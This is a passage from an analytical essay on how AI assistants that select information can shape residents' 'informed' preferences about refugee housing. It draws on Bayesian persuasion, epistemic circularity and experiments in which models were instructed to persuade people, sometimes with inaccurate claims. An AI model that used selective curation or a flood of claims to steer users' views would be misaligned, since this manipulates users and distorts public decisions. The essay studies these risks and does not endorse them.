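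Researchers are still building on the idea of combining human and AI judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) made it a goal for amplified oversight. People behind the agenda have since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant. It plans to build better "judges" of AI behaviour. A judge can be a human, an AI or a combination.

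### Does "informed" refer to the facts or to the briefing?

The definitional circle is vicious on a procedural reading of "informed", where the target is whatever the resident says after going through some process, such as the AI's briefing. It is not vicious on a factual reading, where the target is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts.

On the factual reading, the standard is what she would prefer after learning the relevant facts. Her preferences after the AI's briefing are only an estimate of that, and the estimate may be wrong if the briefing leaves out the article about the other town. On the procedural reading, the standard is whatever she prefers after the briefing, so those preferences meet it by definition, even if the AI's bias determined what the briefing left out.

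Suppose 60% of residents would support the plan if they knew the facts, but only 35% support it after the AI's briefing. The 35% figure is 25 points too low on the factual reading but correct on the procedural reading.

Not all procedural standards are this bad. If the rule is that each side chooses half of the reading, an AI can break it and someone can notice. The problem arises when the procedure amounts to "the AI briefs them".

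Designers should therefore say that they mean the facts. This at least allows for the AI to be wrong. But if the council's only evidence about P(F) is P(B), an AI that learns from the letters will behave the same under either definition. The factual reading removes the vicious circle from the definition but leaves an ordinary error, possibly a large one that nobody notices.

The council could instead let residents decide what counts as being informed. One reason, from Franklin and colleagues, is that conditions such as full information and calm reflection are themselves meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have), and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. But these views can come from the assistant too. A resident who has relied on it happily for a year may well want it to write the briefing. *The self-unalignment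 problem*, an essay about aligning AI with people whose own goals conflict, suggests that appealing to meta-preferences only moves the conflict to the meta-preferences. Many combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, perhaps infinitely many, may be stable once a person reaches them.

### How a loop can settle on the wrong answer

An invented example shows how a preference can become stable without becoming informed. Let c be the resident's concern about refugee housing, from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme), and let s be the share of alarming reports among those she sees. Suppose that

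c = 0.2 + 0.6s

Her concern is then 0.2 if she sees no alarming reports and 0.8 if she sees only alarming ones. The AI follows a reasonable-sounding rule of matching its selection to her interests. Each month it sets s equal to her latest level of concern.

If she starts at 0.1, her concern over the next four months is 0.26, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. If she starts at 0.9, it is 0.74, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.55. Her concern moves 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5 each month, so it approaches 0.5 wherever it starts. At 0.5, the reports she sees produce the same level of concern that led the AI to select them, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

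To the council this could easily look like an informed preference, since she has read a great deal and her view has stopped changing. But the true danger never entered the calculation. Suppose serious trouble followed at some share d of comparable refugee sites, and the AI ties a part w of its selection to that rate, so that s = (1 − w)c + wd. Her concern then settles at

c = (0.2 + 0.6wd) / (0.4 + 0.6w)

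| Part of the selection tied to the true rate | Concern if trouble followed at 5% of sites | Concern if trouble followed at 50% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.23 | 0.50 |

When none of the selection depends on the true rate, the resident ends up at 0.50 either way. Where half the sites had trouble, that is the right result, but only by coincidence. "Right" here means only that it matches how she reacts to a representative set of reports. If she overreacts to accurate reports, showing her accurate reports won't correct this.

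The example gives some reason to think partial remedies help. At a true rate of 5%, tying half the selection to the facts removes about 71% of the excess concern, because it brings in the true rate and weakens the feedback. Tying only a tenth removes about 22%.

With the straight-line relationship, her starting point doesn't matter, but real people may respond differently. They might barely react to a few alarming reports, react sharply once such reports make up about half of what they read, and grow only slightly more concerned after that. A graph of concern against s would then be S-shaped. If the middle of the curve is steep enough, the loop can have two stable outcomes, one calm and one alarmed, with a tipping point between them. Two neighbours with the same assistant could start just either side of the tipping point and end up writing opposite letters. A burglary in the week the resident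 first asked about the barracks could decide what she writes a year later, whereas in the straight-line case its effect would wear off.

### Judging a source by what it taught you

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to take a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. Suppose one of them was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check it, somebody has to look out the window or at a photograph, so the test relies on sense perception too.

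Anyone who accepts the premises of this argument for the reliability of perception is already relying on perception in practice. Alston called this epistemic circularity. The argument isn't logically circular, since the claim that perception is reliable isn't one of its premises. Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source.

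Alston thought this circularity does surprisingly little harm. If a person can be justified in believing what she sees without first showing that her eyes are reliable, she can be justified in believing each premise and can reach the conclusion by ordinary induction. The argument can't persuade anyone who doubts perception, because that person would doubt the premises too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later passage in which Alston admits that a crystal-ball gazer could reason in the same way. If the ball is reliable, its track record can show that it is. Such an argument doesn't help the resident, who needs to find out which sources to trust.

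Jonathan Vogel sharpened the problem in 2000 with an example that Titelbaum examines in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's gas gauge works. She reads the gauge, concludes that the tank contains what the gauge indicates, and notes that the two match. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it absurd even if the gauge is reliable. The resident does something similar if she is reassured when each new summary fits what she learned about refugees from earlier ones.

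Titelbaum explains what is wrong by describing a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows that nothing she finds will justify rejecting it and that, if it is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum argues that, with a few special exceptions, no correct theory of justification allows this, because an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also undermine it. In his example, a king wants to check a rumour that a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has them and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The stories give the king no reason to believe the rumour, however many he hears and even if they are all true.

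The resident can do a little better than the king, because she can notice some errors without an outside source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alvin Goldman's suggestion that people would notice if their vision were randomly unreliable, because it would give them many inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, if the assistant made random errors, it might tell her on Monday that the school had forty free places and on Tuesday that it had ninety. Systematic errors don't produce such contradictions. If the assistant always leaves out towns where things went well, its answers can be entirely consistent.

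She could also ask the assistant whether it is biased. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues, with some qualifications, that asking a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else. If that is right, a resident with grounds to doubt her assistant should doubt what it tells her about the barracks as much as what it tells her about itself. Circular reasoning also can't remove such a doubt. If a neighbour shows her the missing article, the assistant's assurance that it is usually thorough shouldn't restore her trust.

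Philosophers who tolerate the circle for perception often do so because the alternative looks like scepticism. If every source needed a prior guarantee from another source, nobody would know anything. That defence doesn't extend to the assistant, which isn't a basic source, because the resident can check what it says independently by visiting the barracks or telephoning the school in the other town. But it could become basic in practice for facts about distant places. If the school uses the same model to answer enquiries, and her neighbours get their opinions from it, she may be unable to argue for or against trusting the assistant without premises that came from it.

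### Haven't newspapers always done this?

The strongest objection is that this circle is not new. People's beliefs about strangers have always depended on editors and teachers, and more recently on search engines. These sources selected what people learned, and people judged the sources partly by what they had learned from them. If that makes a preference uninformed, hardly anyone has ever had an informed preference about anything far away. Even the invented loop works with a newspaper, since one that printed as much alarm as its average reader already felt would also bring that reader to 0.5.

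This is a good reply to anyone who demands uncurated information, which nobody has ever had, but it doesn't show that an AI curator is no worse than earlier ones. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that people have always handed mental work to tools, often without any decline in their abilities. They argue that AI is different because it can combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. A librarian, several authors and the reader used to share that work, and each could notice what another had missed. Theirs is a position paper, so it argues about the consequences more than it measures them.

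Relying on one system also prevents errors from cancelling out. Suppose each of ten newspapers shifts its readers' concern by 0.1, up or down at random, and residents divide evenly among them. The town's average concern will typically be off by about 0.03 (0.1 divided by the square root of ten). If everyone uses one assistant that shifts concern by 0.1, the average is off by the full 0.1, and comparing letters won't reveal it. Towns with a single newspaper had the same problem, but few people would consider them models of informed opinion.

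Personalization makes the loop faster and more private. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future AI agents to adapt continuously to each user's preferences and behaviour through feedback loops. Nobody else sees what an assistant selects for one resident. A newspaper, by contrast, can adapt only to its readers as a group, and they all get the same pages, so a neighbour can say that the front page is alarmist and a rival paper can print what it left out.

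Omissions are harder to notice too. A page of search results shows the links she didn't open, while a four-paragraph answer may not show that any articles were left out. But she can ask an assistant for the best case against her own view, which no newspaper would write for her on request. That could be an improvement for many people. It should work well for gaps caused by how she phrased her question, but less well for gaps caused by the model.

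The most important difference is that the same AI informs the residents and learns from their answers. Newspapers learned from their sales, but in most towns somebody else read the letters and made the decisions, and that person had usually read other sources. Shared errors and hidden omissions do harm even when an independent council weighs the letters. When the AI that briefed the residents also takes their answers as its target, its errors can become the standard by which the council judges its work.

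### When is a circle harmless?

Some circular methods work well. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person goes back and forth between her moral principles and her judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together and support each other. This is reasonable as long as she keeps meeting cases that nobody chose to suit her principles. Suppose the resident believes that towns should take in people who are in danger. She then hears of a village of three hundred facing the same request, finds she can't accept what her principle implies, and has to change something. If an AI had supplied all her cases and chosen only the ones that fitted, her views would be just as coherent, but their coherence would give her much less reason to trust them.

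People also calibrate instruments against each other. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a fault. Two thermometers from a batch with the scale printed two degrees too high will agree in every room, and the error will show only when they are tested against a known temperature, such as that of melting ice. Checking the resident's assistant against a second chatbot that runs on the same model is a bit like comparing two thermometers from that batch.

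In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that philosophers shouldn't reject all bootstrapping, and that some fairly modest restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science are enough. For an AI that selects information, Titelbaum's principle suggests requiring that the check be able to fail.

The test is therefore whether, if the AI's selection were wrong in a particular way, something it didn't select would turn out differently and the process would respond. In the invented loop, the resident's final level of concern must change when the true rate of trouble changes. When the true rate goes from 5% to 50%, concern stays at 0.50 in the closed loop but rises from 0.31 to 0.50 in the version with half its selection tied to the facts. Marchal and colleagues include a related requirement, falsifiability, among the properties of a trustworthy AI agent.

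An outside signal helps only if the process responds to it. The council could publish what happened at every refugee site in the country, and this would change nothing if the AI kept matching its selection to each reader's concern. Responsiveness isn't enough either, because even if an AI revises its briefings after every complaint, people who know only what it told them won't complain about what it left out.

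The test is easier to apply to facts than to values, because no independent check like the bowl of melting ice can settle what the town owes the refugees. But the resident's answer rests partly on how dangerous she thinks they are, and how dangerous they are is a factual question. Suppose that if her assistant had left out the town forty miles away, her cousin there would have told her how things went, and she would have rewritten her letter. Then the circle is fairly harmless in her case, even if she never sets out to check her assistant. It is vicious if the assistant could have left out that town, and every town like it, and nothing else she was likely to see or hear would have revealed the omission.

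## Can a selection of true statements change what an informed person prefers?

Suppose a thousand towns have housed refugees, there is one report on each town, and 50 of the reports are alarming. The resident's assistant shows her ten of these reports. All ten are true, and four are alarming. If she treats them as a fair sample, she will think that about 40% of such towns ran into trouble, when the right figure is 5%. Ten reports drawn at random would include four or more alarming ones less than once in a thousand draws, but she can't tell from the ten reports alone how unlikely they are.

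She could correct her estimate if she knew how the assistant chose the reports. It picked 4 of the 50 alarming reports (8%) and 6 of the 950 calm ones (0.6%), so an alarming report was about 12.7 times as likely to reach her. If she divides her odds of 4 to 6 by 12.7, she gets 1 to 19, or 5%, but the 12.7 depends on the 990 reports she never saw.

This resident reasoned badly because she treated the selected facts as a representative sample. An informed-preference standard requires good reasoning as well as facts, but selection can change what even a careful reader prefers, including one who knows exactly how the curator chooses.

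### A careful reader who knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether anyone can sway a perfectly rational person just by choosing what information to produce. In their example, a judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome honestly.

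The same numbers apply to the resident. Before reading anything, she thinks the chance that a refugee site will bring serious danger is 0.3. She supports keeping refugees out if that chance is 0.5 or more, so she initially supports opening the site. A curator who wants refugees kept out publishes one report about each site, either alarming or calm. Both kinds are true, since even a safe site has usually had a burglary nearby.

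If the curator ran alarming reports only about dangerous sites, the resident would learn the truth every time and support exclusion at 30% of sites. The curator can do better by also running alarming reports about some of the safe ones. Let q be the share of safe sites that get one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her estimate after an alarming report is

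P(danger, given an alarming report) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the curator can raise q as high as 3/7. With that rule, a hundred sites divide as follows.

| | Dangerous sites | Safe sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming report | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Calm report | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After an alarming report, she puts the chance of danger at 30 in 60, exactly 0.5, and supports exclusion. After a calm report, she knows the site is safe. She therefore supports exclusion at 60 of 100 sites, twice as many as she would with full information, even though she knows the rule and what the curator wants, and updates correctly every time.

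This works because correct updating fixes only the average of her beliefs. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before she read anything. The curator can't raise that average, but it can choose how her beliefs are spread around it. Making her certain that 40 sites are safe doesn't change her position on them, because she would have supported opening them anyway. But it lets the curator raise her estimate of the danger at the other 60 enough that she changes sides. A survey that measured only her average belief about danger would find no effect.

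More generally, if someone starts at probability p and changes sides at a higher probability t, a curator can persuade her in at most p/t of cases. A resident who opposed a site only when she was 90% sure of danger would support exclusion at no more than 33% of sites, barely more than under full information. One who changed sides at 35% could support it at up to 86%. People who will act on a modest chance of harm are thus the easiest to persuade, which is one reason beliefs about threats need separate treatment.

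Without any reports, she would have opened every site and been wrong about the 30 dangerous ones. After reading the curator's reports, she is wrong about 30 safe ones instead, so she has gained nothing if she minds the two mistakes equally. Her aims haven't changed, since she still wants safe sites open and dangerous ones closed.

Her support for exclusion is also fragile. At exactly 0.5, she has no more reason to choose one side than the other, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the curator wants. One slightly reassuring fact from another source would change her mind, so even if she has reasoned correctly, she lacks adequate information about the 30 safe sites that alarmed her.

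The model assumes that the curator settles on a rule in advance and can't depart from it after seeing the facts. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) states the 60% result under this condition. Without it, a curator who had seen that a site was safe would always be tempted to run the alarming report. The resident would expect this and ignore alarming reports. An AI model may meet the condition better than a newspaper editor, because its makers set its behaviour in training and the same model then answers everyone.

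The model also assumes that she knows the rule, which is much less realistic for an AI assistant. The 60% ceiling depends on this assumption. If she instead believes that alarming reports appear only where there is danger, each one makes her certain of danger. A curator could then run one about every site and win her support for exclusion at all 100.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on the curator's motive. Suppose a company trains an assistant to choose the reports that people read to the end, and it ends up running alarming reports about every dangerous site and three in seven safe sites. The resident's letters would be the same as if someone had planned this selection.

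### Can suspicion or competition force the facts out?

An older, more encouraging result comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who separately showed in 1981 that someone who can withhold information but can't lie may end up revealing everything. Suppose a curator who favours exclusion holds a verified figure for the share of refugee sites that had trouble, and that 5%, 20% and 50% are equally likely. If the curator never published the figure, the resident would guess the average, 25%. The curator therefore gains by publishing a figure of 50%. The resident knows this, so she takes silence to mean 5% or 20%, an average of 12.5%. The curator then gains by publishing a figure of 20% as well, so silence can only mean 5%.

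She learns the figure in every case, but only because she knows that the curator has it and which side the curator favours. If she wrongly thinks her assistant favours the refugees, she will take its silence to mean the figure is 50% when it is 5%. She also has to notice that the figure is missing, which is harder when an assistant gives a short answer than when a company publishes no safety record for its car.

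Competing sources could help even a reader who isn't suspicious. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that greater competition between sources tends to increase the information they reveal. In the example of the hundred sites, alarming reports leave the resident believing that each of 60 sites has a 0.5 probability of being dangerous. A second source that favours the refugees could bring her below 0.5 by publishing something only mildly reassuring. The first source would then have to respond with better evidence about the sites that really are dangerous. If both can keep responding, they stop only when neither can gain from what she doesn't know, which in this example means she knows the truth about every site.

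Laboratory evidence supports both parts of the theory. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had people play the game with one sender and then with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. A single sender used a noisy signal, much as the prosecutor does, and the receiver followed it. Two senders revealed more in total, and the first sender used less noise.

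The result about competition assumes that each source can investigate exactly what its rival has blurred, and that the sources want different things. Two assistants that both favour whatever holds attention aren't rivals in this sense, even if their makers compete for customers. Competition also helps the resident only if she receives both sides' evidence. If the refugees' supporters publish a rebuttal and she reads only what her assistant passes on, the assistant's selection determines whether she sees it.

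### One page of results, summarised two ways

Real readers are less naive than the first resident and less careful than the second. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came close to measuring the effect of selection alone on such readers. In an experiment with hypotheses registered in advance, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

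About a fifth of the participants saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the summary from the headlines and snippets on that page and to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no facts. The groups spent about the same time reading.

People then rated their attitudes, intentions and support for related policies on six-point scales. The shifts below are all towards the summary's stance, compared with people who saw no summary. Cohen's d is the size of a shift divided by how widely answers vary.

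| Outcome | After a benefit summary | After a harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (d = 0.25) | 0.40 points (d = 0.27) |
| Intention to consume or use it | 0.15 points, not significant | 0.35 points (d = 0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points, not significant | 0.34 points (d = 0.23) |

These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they could matter in a vote. If opinion in a town were spread in a bell curve around an even split, a shift of d = 0.23 would turn a 50–50 vote into roughly 59–41.

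The data don't establish that warnings and reassurance differ in their effect on policy views, though the table seems to suggest that only warnings have one. When Xu and colleagues compared the two framings directly, the difference in their effect on policy support was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). A statistically significant effect doesn't always differ significantly from one that isn't. Participants rated the harm summaries as more useful, but they didn't trust them more.

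The attitude results show most clearly that selection can take people away from their informed preferences. The two summaries drew on the same twelve results, but the benefit summary raised the average attitude and the harm summary lowered it. Nobody knows what the participants' average would have been if they had known everything about raw milk, but at least one summary must have moved people away from it. The harm summary did so if that fully informed average was above the no-summary group's, and the benefit summary did if it was below.

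Several of the effects were stronger among people who trusted AI more. Benefit summaries changed their attitudes and intentions more, and harm summaries changed their intentions and policy support more. Benefit summaries also had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. These findings suggest that someone reading about refugee housing for the first time, through an assistant she likes, may be especially easy to influence. They are less certain than the main results, though, because people rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, which could have affected their ratings.

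Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top changed attitudes somewhat more, but had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. So placement seems to matter less than having a summary at all.

Participants saw one page, with no follow-up, and half finished in under five minutes. They couldn't click on anything or ask their own question. Some of the results contained false health claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the experiment didn't test only true statements. The false claims alone can't explain the effects, because people who saw no summary saw the same claims. But repeating a claim in an official-looking box may make it more persuasive, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of leaving the other side out.

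These participants had all twelve results on the page, including the four that contradicted the summary. The resident is worse off in this respect because she would have to look for contradictory results herself.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Unlike a summary, an assistant can also argue back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade its partner of an assigned position, and people rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. The study covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

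The models used one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the other person's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points more than no persuasive conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the person added less than a point, despite widespread worry about AI that tailors its arguments. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

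Many of the additional claims were wrong. An automated check, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims overall as accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information reduced its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, the same instruction reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger model, from 70% to 56%.

The models seem to have persuaded people without relying on false claims. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If so, a model that made only true claims could probably persuade about as well, provided it could find enough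 of them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. On ten British policy questions, AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours.

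The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared. By then the debaters had also practised against it and studied its replies.

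Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be a version of the naive reader's mistake, because the speaker chose how many claims to make, and a listener who hears 37 for one side can't infer from that how many there are for the other.

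People were poor at checking what they heard. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Persuasion also affected donations in the fourth experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

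None of this shows that the conversations left people worse informed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so the effect depends on what the AI replaces. A resident who hears 37 mostly accurate points against the barracks may know more than one who saw a single angry leaflet, though she would still be missing the points in favour.

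### Selection that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, somebody told the AI which side to favor. A campaign group could likewise build a chatbot that argues against the barracks, but residents could find out who was behind it, and the group's opponents could build their own. Nobody instructed the resident's assistant to oppose the plan, so if its selection favors one side, there may be no one who knows about it or could be held accountable for it.

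Early evidence came from models that are now well out of date. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which four models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, summarised a thousand news interviews and a thousand product reviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in about 22% of cases, though some of the differences could be classifier errors.

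In the news interviews, the models turned negative originals into neutral summaries somewhat more often (9 to 13% of the time) than they turned neutral originals into negative summaries (about 8%). That counts against any assumption that AI summaries drift towards alarm, but a summary that makes a real danger sound routine also misinforms people. Alessa and colleagues measured only the texts and assumed, from older research on framing, that the changes would affect readers.

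The clearest evidence from current models concerns the user's own wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, about ten contentious topics. They worded the same question in two ways, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". They also varied the assumptions built into the questions and what the models knew about the user. They scored every answer on a five-point scale from one political side to the other.

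Every model leaned towards the side that the wording suggested, by 0.74 points on average. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Reversals were less common when the models wrote free text, as an assistant normally would, than when they chose from a list. The free-text rates were 9.8% for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones.

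Assumptions built into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. For example, one question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. This result is harder to interpret because the two versions are different questions, and a model may just be responding to the point the user raised. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's politics. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model.

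The causal circle could therefore begin with the resident's first question. If she asks how much strain illegal immigrants put on schools and her neighbour asks how refugee children settle in, the same assistant may give them answers that lean in different directions. Each answer could affect how they phrase the next question. The AI in the invented loop followed a rule to match its selection to the reader's existing concern, but models seem to do something similar without such a rule.

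This is less worrying for her because vocabulary had its smallest average effect on immigration, at 0.28 points, and its largest on Gaza and gun control, at more than a full point each. It is also less worrying because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the stance of single answers. They didn't examine which facts the models included or left out, or test how the answers affected readers.

Xu and Hackenburg and their colleagues measured how people responded to an AI that was told to take a side. Alessa, Macmillan-Scott and their colleagues gave the AI no side to take, but measured only text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies, including one by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots with no instruction to persuade, as evidence that ordinary political conversations with AI can shift people's views. It is still unknown how large those shifts are when an assistant chooses what someone reads about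 a public decision, and whether they move her towards or away from what she would want if she knew the facts.

### Months of reading

The resident read for a month, but many people will use an assistant for years. Experiments on persuasion give some evidence of how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The later project went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after they had talked about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared.

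This is reassuring if people have only one such conversation, but much less so if they use an assistant every day, because each conversation starts before the effect of the last one has worn off. Suppose an assistant's selection moves the resident's view by only 0.3 points a day on a 100-point scale, which is about the effect of one additional claim in the 2025 experiments. Suppose also that the effects add up, and that each fades steadily so that 40% is left after a month. Her view would then settle about 10 points from where it would otherwise have been, roughly as far as one full conversation with a model trying to persuade her would move it.

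Effects may not add up like this. People get used to a source, stop reading or hear something different at work, and the tenth article about burglaries probably moves them less than the first. Effects could also add up faster, if each answer leaves people a little more anxious when they ask the next question. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test repeated conversations, but small daily effects are hard to detect. Their estimates of AI's lead over human persuaders have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, five times the daily shift in this example, so a one-day experiment of that size would most likely detect no effect from the assistant.

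## Why are beliefs about threats the hardest case?

An article about rents can change the resident's mind by changing what she expects the refugee plan to do. An article about danger can also change whom she thinks the town has obligations to. It may move her from an inclusive moral attitude, which extends moral concern to outsiders such as the refugees, to an exclusive one, which restricts it to her own group. A council that wants to know what residents think they owe the refugees therefore has to ask what made the residents afraid or kept them calm.

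### A moral response that depends on danger

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), explain exclusive morality by comparing it to the armour of the water flea. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it in safe water would be a waste. Biologists call a trait adaptively plastic if the same genes produce different results to suit different environments.

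Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. It helped protect early human groups from raids, disease and competition for food, but it also deprived them of trade, marriages and alliances. They argue that people therefore evolved to respond to threat cues, which are anything a person takes as a sign of danger, especially from another group, whether or not the danger is real. Exclusive attitudes tend to develop where such cues are common, and inclusive attitudes can develop where they are rare. They describe the mechanism as a toggle but allow that a dial may be a better comparison, since a morality can be more or less inclusive.

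On this theory, inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only where people have largely escaped violence, scarcity and epidemics. Buchanan and Powell think it also requires markets, which reward people for dealing fairly with strangers, and ways of spreading ideas. The British campaign against slavery took place in a fairly secure and prosperous country where many people could read. Campaigners sent artists aboard slave ships under false pretences and circulated their drawings of the conditions.

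People respond to the danger they perceive, which is what matters for the resident. In chapter 7, Buchanan and Powell write that perceptions of threat "need not be veridical", or true. Buchanan likewise writes in *Précis* (2020), a summary of his next book, that people tend towards tribal responses if enough of them live in harsh conditions or believe that they do.

One bias makes such beliefs especially easy to produce. Buchanan and Powell, drawing on work by Sarah-Jane Leslie, describe how someone who learns that one member of another group behaved violently may conclude that the whole group is violent. This apparently happens only with very bad behaviour, so a story about a refugee who pulled a child out of a river doesn't convince readers that refugees are brave. If so, an assistant that paired every alarming report with a heartening one, all true, could still leave the resident more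 afraid than she was before.

Buchanan and Powell trace the bias to two mistakes that did unequal harm. An early human who took a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be killed, while one who made the opposite mistake only lost a chance to cooperate. Natural selection would then have favoured people who raised many false alarms.

The book mostly blames leaders who spread fear because they gain from it. These leaders need a way to reach people, from the printing press to Twitter, and an audience that defers to teachers, doctors or other authorities. In Nazi Germany, a manual instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to racial comrades. An AI assistant can also reach many people, and the Reuters Institute's survey suggests that it receives much of the same deference. It could spread a false belief about danger even if no one had a motive to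 spread it.

### How a false belief can come true

A false belief that the refugees are hostile could help to make them hostile, whereas a false belief that the barracks has no kitchen doesn't remove the kitchen. In Buchanan and Powell's account, people who wrongly see another group as hostile act against it, and the other group becomes afraid and responds in kind. The first group then sees the behaviour it expected. They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that the other side can mistake even a purely defensive response for aggression. Forcing a group into bad housing can likewise seem to confirm that its members spread crime or disease.

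This causes a problem for anyone who hopes to fix the resident's beliefs by making them accurate. Suppose that serious trouble follows at 5% of refugee sites in welcoming towns and at 40% in hostile ones, and that the hostility causes the difference. Suppose also that a town turns hostile if it expects more than a 20% chance of trouble. A town that expects 5% will then be welcoming and face a 5% chance, while a town that expects 40% will be hostile and face a 40% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, and records from similar towns would support each.

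An assistant could avoid this by giving the resident both rates and explaining why they differ. She would then know that the danger depends partly on what she and her neighbours do. Even a carefully calculated single figure for "towns like yours" would leave that out.

False alarms are also hard to discover afterwards. If the council leaves the barracks empty because of letters from frightened people, nobody in the town finds out how the refugees would have behaved. Misplaced reassurance is easier to discover because the site opens and people see what happens, but by then the harm may have been done.

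### How well supported is the theory?

Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, objects that the evolutionary part of Buchanan and Powell's story goes well beyond the evidence. Archaeologists can find footprints and fragments of pots, but they have to guess what the people who left them wanted or feared, and several stories fit the same remains. Clarke argues that Buchanan and Powell choose theirs partly because they favour innate causes, accept a history centred on men, and assume that liberal societies are morally better. She asks why they don't consider that morality might have an entirely cultural origin.

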